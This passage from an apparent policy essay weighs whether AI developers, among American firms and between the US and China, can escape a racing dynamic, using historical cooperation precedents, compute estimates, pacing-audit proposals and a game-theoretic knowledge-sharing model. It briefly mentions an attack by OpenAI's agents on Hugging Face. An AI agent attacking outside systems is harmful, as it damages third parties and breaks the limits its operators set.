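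Benchmark scores show no sign of a slowdown. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. Epoch's November 2026 brief put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, at 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That gain took about two months, compared with about four at the earlier rate. A single jump is weak evidence that progress is accelerating, and some of the work behind the new model probably predates the September proposals. But no company has announced that it is developing its models more slowly than it could, or by how much.

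## Which conditions for escape hold for AI competition

Rivals who escaped earlier traps usually had favorable conditions, such as a small number of players or a way to watch one another. Some of these conditions hold for AI. Which ones hold can depend on the rivalry, since American companies share a government and courts, unlike the United States and China.

Here, a condition counts as present if rivals could rely on it today, partly present if it exists but has a serious gap, and absent if rivals would have to create it.

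### A small group in a close race

The fur seal treaty needed only four signatures, and the group at the front of AI is about as small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
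| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

China is the only other country with well-funded, highly skilled labs pursuing frontier AI, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Both rivalries therefore meet the condition of having few players.

The competitors are also close together, which makes restraint harder. In May, Anthropic estimated that the United States led China by several months or more. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it is not neutral, but the estimate is modest. Suppose China is six months behind, and American developers slow to half their normal speed while Chinese developers do not slow down. China then catches up in 12 months. If the Americans slow only to 80% of normal speed, catching up takes 30 months.

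Chinese developers might slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A Chinese slowdown would give the Americans more time, but it is hard to say how much.

### Concentrated chips and efficient training

Törbel could protect its pasture because outsiders had no right to graze there. The nearest equivalent in AI is control over chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the few companies that own it could cut off their access.

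However, training a frontier model takes only a small part of this hardware. Kaplan reported in December that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 32,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is less than 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 3,200.

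Experiments and failed runs take far more computing power than the final run, so a newcomer with 32,000 chips could not simply reproduce Claude. A reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest Claude models may also have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Others may therefore need more chips for the same result, at least until they learn the same methods.

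Copying makes access even harder to control. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and remove its safeguards. Chinese labs have released the weights of many capable models, although Anthropic noted in May that they seemed to be keeping their best ones private.

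Access is thus partly closed in both rivalries. Chips keep most newcomers from reaching the frontier first but are much less of an obstacle to following a few months later.

### What inspectors could check

Farmers around Valencia could watch one another open and close their irrigation gates. Outsiders can see large AI data centers, but not what runs inside them. Epoch AI based its estimates on companies' power figures, financial filings and its own study of major sites. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. The estimate for Google DeepMind has a wide range because outsiders can't tell how much of Google's computing power goes to the lab.

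To verify a slowdown, inspectors would need the companies' own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job run on its chips and the chip-hours it uses. The company would then sort the jobs into research that advances capabilities and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In one example, pacing cuts the share of compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%.

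Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, it would have been about 105,000 H100s at OpenAI in late 2025. That is enough to do three training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at the same time, so an auditor could confirm a broad slowdown and still miss a model trained in secret.

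Companies could also disguise capabilities research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't easily get around and that experts can apply consistently. Counting everything a company does would meet both tests but would also restrict safety research and service to customers, so they propose a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities research.

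Algorithms are the hardest to observe. A researcher's idea may need little computing power to test and can make every later training run more efficient. Internal models are nearly as hard to observe, because a developer can use one for research long before releasing it. Even insiders have trouble judging what these models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

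Some monitoring has started anyway. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has since published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on how it divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

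These steps provide partial monitoring among American companies, though only some take part. There is none between the United States and China, neither of which has agreed to inspections of its data centers. Inspectors who checked training runs might learn how to copy them, and the same conflict between openness and secrecy has prevented arms agreements. Counting chips would expose fewer secrets, but it would miss smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

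### Will there be another round?

The threat of retaliation works only if rivals expect to keep competing, and so far they have. The lead has changed hands, and each new model gives competitors a chance to respond. Anthropic wrote in May that calling the contest with China a race gives the false impression of a finish line.

The blogger nostalgebraist writes in a 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI pulled ahead in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length and its progress roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic caught up after its own progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason.

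The opposite fear is that AI will soon do so much of the research that no one can ever catch the leader. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had earlier compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

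One reason to doubt such a runaway lead is that many better algorithms deliver their full gains only in very large training runs. If computing power stopped growing, some of those gains would stop too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress. If so, this objection is weak, but that doesn't show that a runaway lead will happen.

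Past changes of leader are good evidence about races between teams of human researchers, but weaker evidence about a race in which AI does most of the research. The fear that the next lead will be permanent can also do harm even if it is wrong, because a company that shares it has no reason to worry about later retaliation. Repeated play is partly present in both rivalries, but it could disappear quickly.

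### Trading knowledge for restraint

Sealskins were easy to divide, so the owners of the islands could compensate the countries that stopped hunting at sea with a share of the skins. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader in AI could offer knowledge instead. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't use it to build bombs.

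In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery that improves ordinary AI. Any new discovery at the frontier might also be transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race. Experiments can cause accidents that hurt both states.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to win, and there are fewer accidents because only one side experiments.

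Paying the laggard may not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays the laggard to stop advancing, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will not agree. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking a promise.

Whether the pact is possible can depend on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one worked example, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard won't give up because its chance of winning is too good. The leader won't keep sharing if the gap is three or more, because it has too little to fear from a race. The leader makes a discovery in 40% of periods, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the final one, so the pact lasts 25 periods on average.

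Higher stakes can help prevent a race. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 per period to 1, no gap between the leader and the laggard prevents a race, because the leader would rather race than share. But when ordinary AI is worth little, a large enough gap always prevents one, because a distant laggard either accepts the deal or drops out.

The pact can sometimes hold without perfect monitoring. In a version where the laggard can do research in secret, cheating may not be worthwhile if the breakthrough is likely to be far off or accidents would be severe. But many AI developers expect a breakthrough within a few years, which makes secret research more tempting.

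Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to an early draft that asked them to forgo the bomb and offered nothing in return, and the final text promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Security guarantees from allies explain part of this restraint. Some studies also found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb.

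The same trade would be harder with AI. A country can supply a nuclear power station without supplying a bomb, but a better general-purpose model that writes business software can also help build its successor. Sharing it might therefore speed up the laggard's research. China already learns from American models through distillation without giving up anything in return, so the United States has less to offer. Current American policy is also to withhold technology. The laggard would also have to accept that its rival will reach the most powerful AI first, and China has given no sign that it would.

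Divisible gains are absent between the two countries for now. They are partly present among American companies, which could earn money by moving computing power from research to serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's (2026) example, pacing raises the share of computing power that serves customers from 19% to 51%. If there were enough paying customers, the added revenue would partly make up for slowing down.

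### Leverage over those who stay out

The United States and Britain could spread their bank capital standard because foreign banks needed access to New York and London. American leverage in AI comes from chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Assuming $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 50,000 chips. Chinese companies have also trained models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. As of May, American law covered the sale of such chips but not remote access to them.

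Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to others. Countries that met its standards could join later, so the arrangement would resemble the fur seal treaty's closed market. The controls that Anthropic described in May are instead meant to keep China behind. If China can't get the chips whatever it does, the controls give it no reason to slow its own development.

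The US government has more direct leverage over American companies, and it used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But it opposes a slowdown, and no law penalizes a company for developing AI too fast. The leverage condition therefore partly holds in both rivalries, because the government has power but does not use it to enforce restraint.

### Agreement about the danger

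The harm from phossy jaw was obvious to anyone who saw a victim, and a safe substitute made it clear what the limit should be. AI has not yet caused a comparable injury. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face alarmed people in the industry, but Amodei acknowledged that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

There is even less agreement on where the danger starts. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵, since June. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, a much smaller uncertainty about the threshold, roughly 7%, was enough to undo cooperation.

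Several American AI leaders now describe the danger in similar terms, so this condition partly holds among companies. Politicians are less persuaded. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals.

The condition is absent between the United States and China. The planned hotline suggests that both worry about accidents, but neither has named a level of capability it considers too dangerous. Safety practices also differ. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year, but also that more Chinese researchers are becoming concerned.

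### A list from 2019

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, drew up an early list of conditions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They wanted companies to keep up their spending on safety while competing on everything else, a less demanding goal than slowing down.

Their list follows from the payoffs. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, a company should hold back when

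pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

Each of their five factors changes one part of this formula:

| Factor | What helps | Since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher p | Mixed |
| Shared upside | A higher R | Little changed |
| Low exposure | A higher S | Worse |
| Low advantage | A lower T | Worse |
| Shared downside | A lower P | Stronger |

In the earlier example with a 50% risk of disaster (R = 3, S = 0, T = 2.5, P = 0.5), the threshold for p was 50%. If customers rewarded the safer company enough to raise S to 0.25, the threshold would fall to one third.

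Trust has grown in one respect. Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's internal perplexity figures even though they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But such disclosures only show how capable a company's models are, not whether it would keep a promise to slow down.

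Exposure and advantage have become less favorable to escape because the leading companies are close together and the potential reward has grown. Karpf cites Anthropic's estimate of a $30 trillion potential market. Anthropic also decided it could no longer promise to pause alone. The shared downside, however, is stronger because more company leaders believe unrestrained racing could be disastrous for all of them.

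Askell and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI first. Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI, and the two still compete. OpenAI could reply that nobody has met the condition yet, and promises with vague conditions are weak because they allow this kind of reply.

They also warned that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round, giving competitors less reason to cooperate. That warning looks more relevant now than in 2019.

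### Is AI too different from every precedent?

Stafford and Trager identify one important difference between AI competition and an arms race, which is that each advance in AI may be worth more than the last. A country that can already destroy its rival gains little from more warheads, so it can stop building them. Software is also easy to copy, and the same AI system can be sold as a product, used as a weapon and put to work on research.

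Most of these features have appeared before in separate technologies. Like AI, biological weapons are easy to reproduce, and uranium enrichment has civilian uses. AI's ability to speed up its own development has no close precedent, and it could leave rivals too little time to detect a breach and respond.

Lessons that depend on having plenty of time to respond therefore apply poorly to AI. New START could rely on a few inspections a year because a country needed a long time to gain much by cheating. Lessons about incentives apply better, because AI companies have the same reason as navies and banks to shift their effort to whatever an agreement leaves out.

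If AI were too different from past cases for their successes to count as evidence, their failures would not count either. The objection would then leave the prospects for an agreement uncertain rather than show that it is bound to fail.

### The conditions as of December 2026

| Condition | Historical example | Between US companies | Between the US and China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
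| Few players | Fur seal treaty | Present | Present | The players are close together |
| Closed access | Törbel's pastures | Partly present | Partly present | Followers can copy models and train them efficiently |
| Monitoring | Valencia's canals | Partly present | Absent | Algorithms and internal models are hard to see |
| Repeated play | Rotating fishing spots in Alanya | Partly present | Partly present | One lead might become permanent |
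| Divisible gains | Shared sealskins | Partly present | Absent | Shared knowledge can speed up a rival |
| A leader with leverage | Basel capital accord | Partly present | Partly present | The US government opposes a slowdown |
| A visible, agreed harm | White phosphorus matches | Partly present | Absent | Nobody knows where the danger begins |
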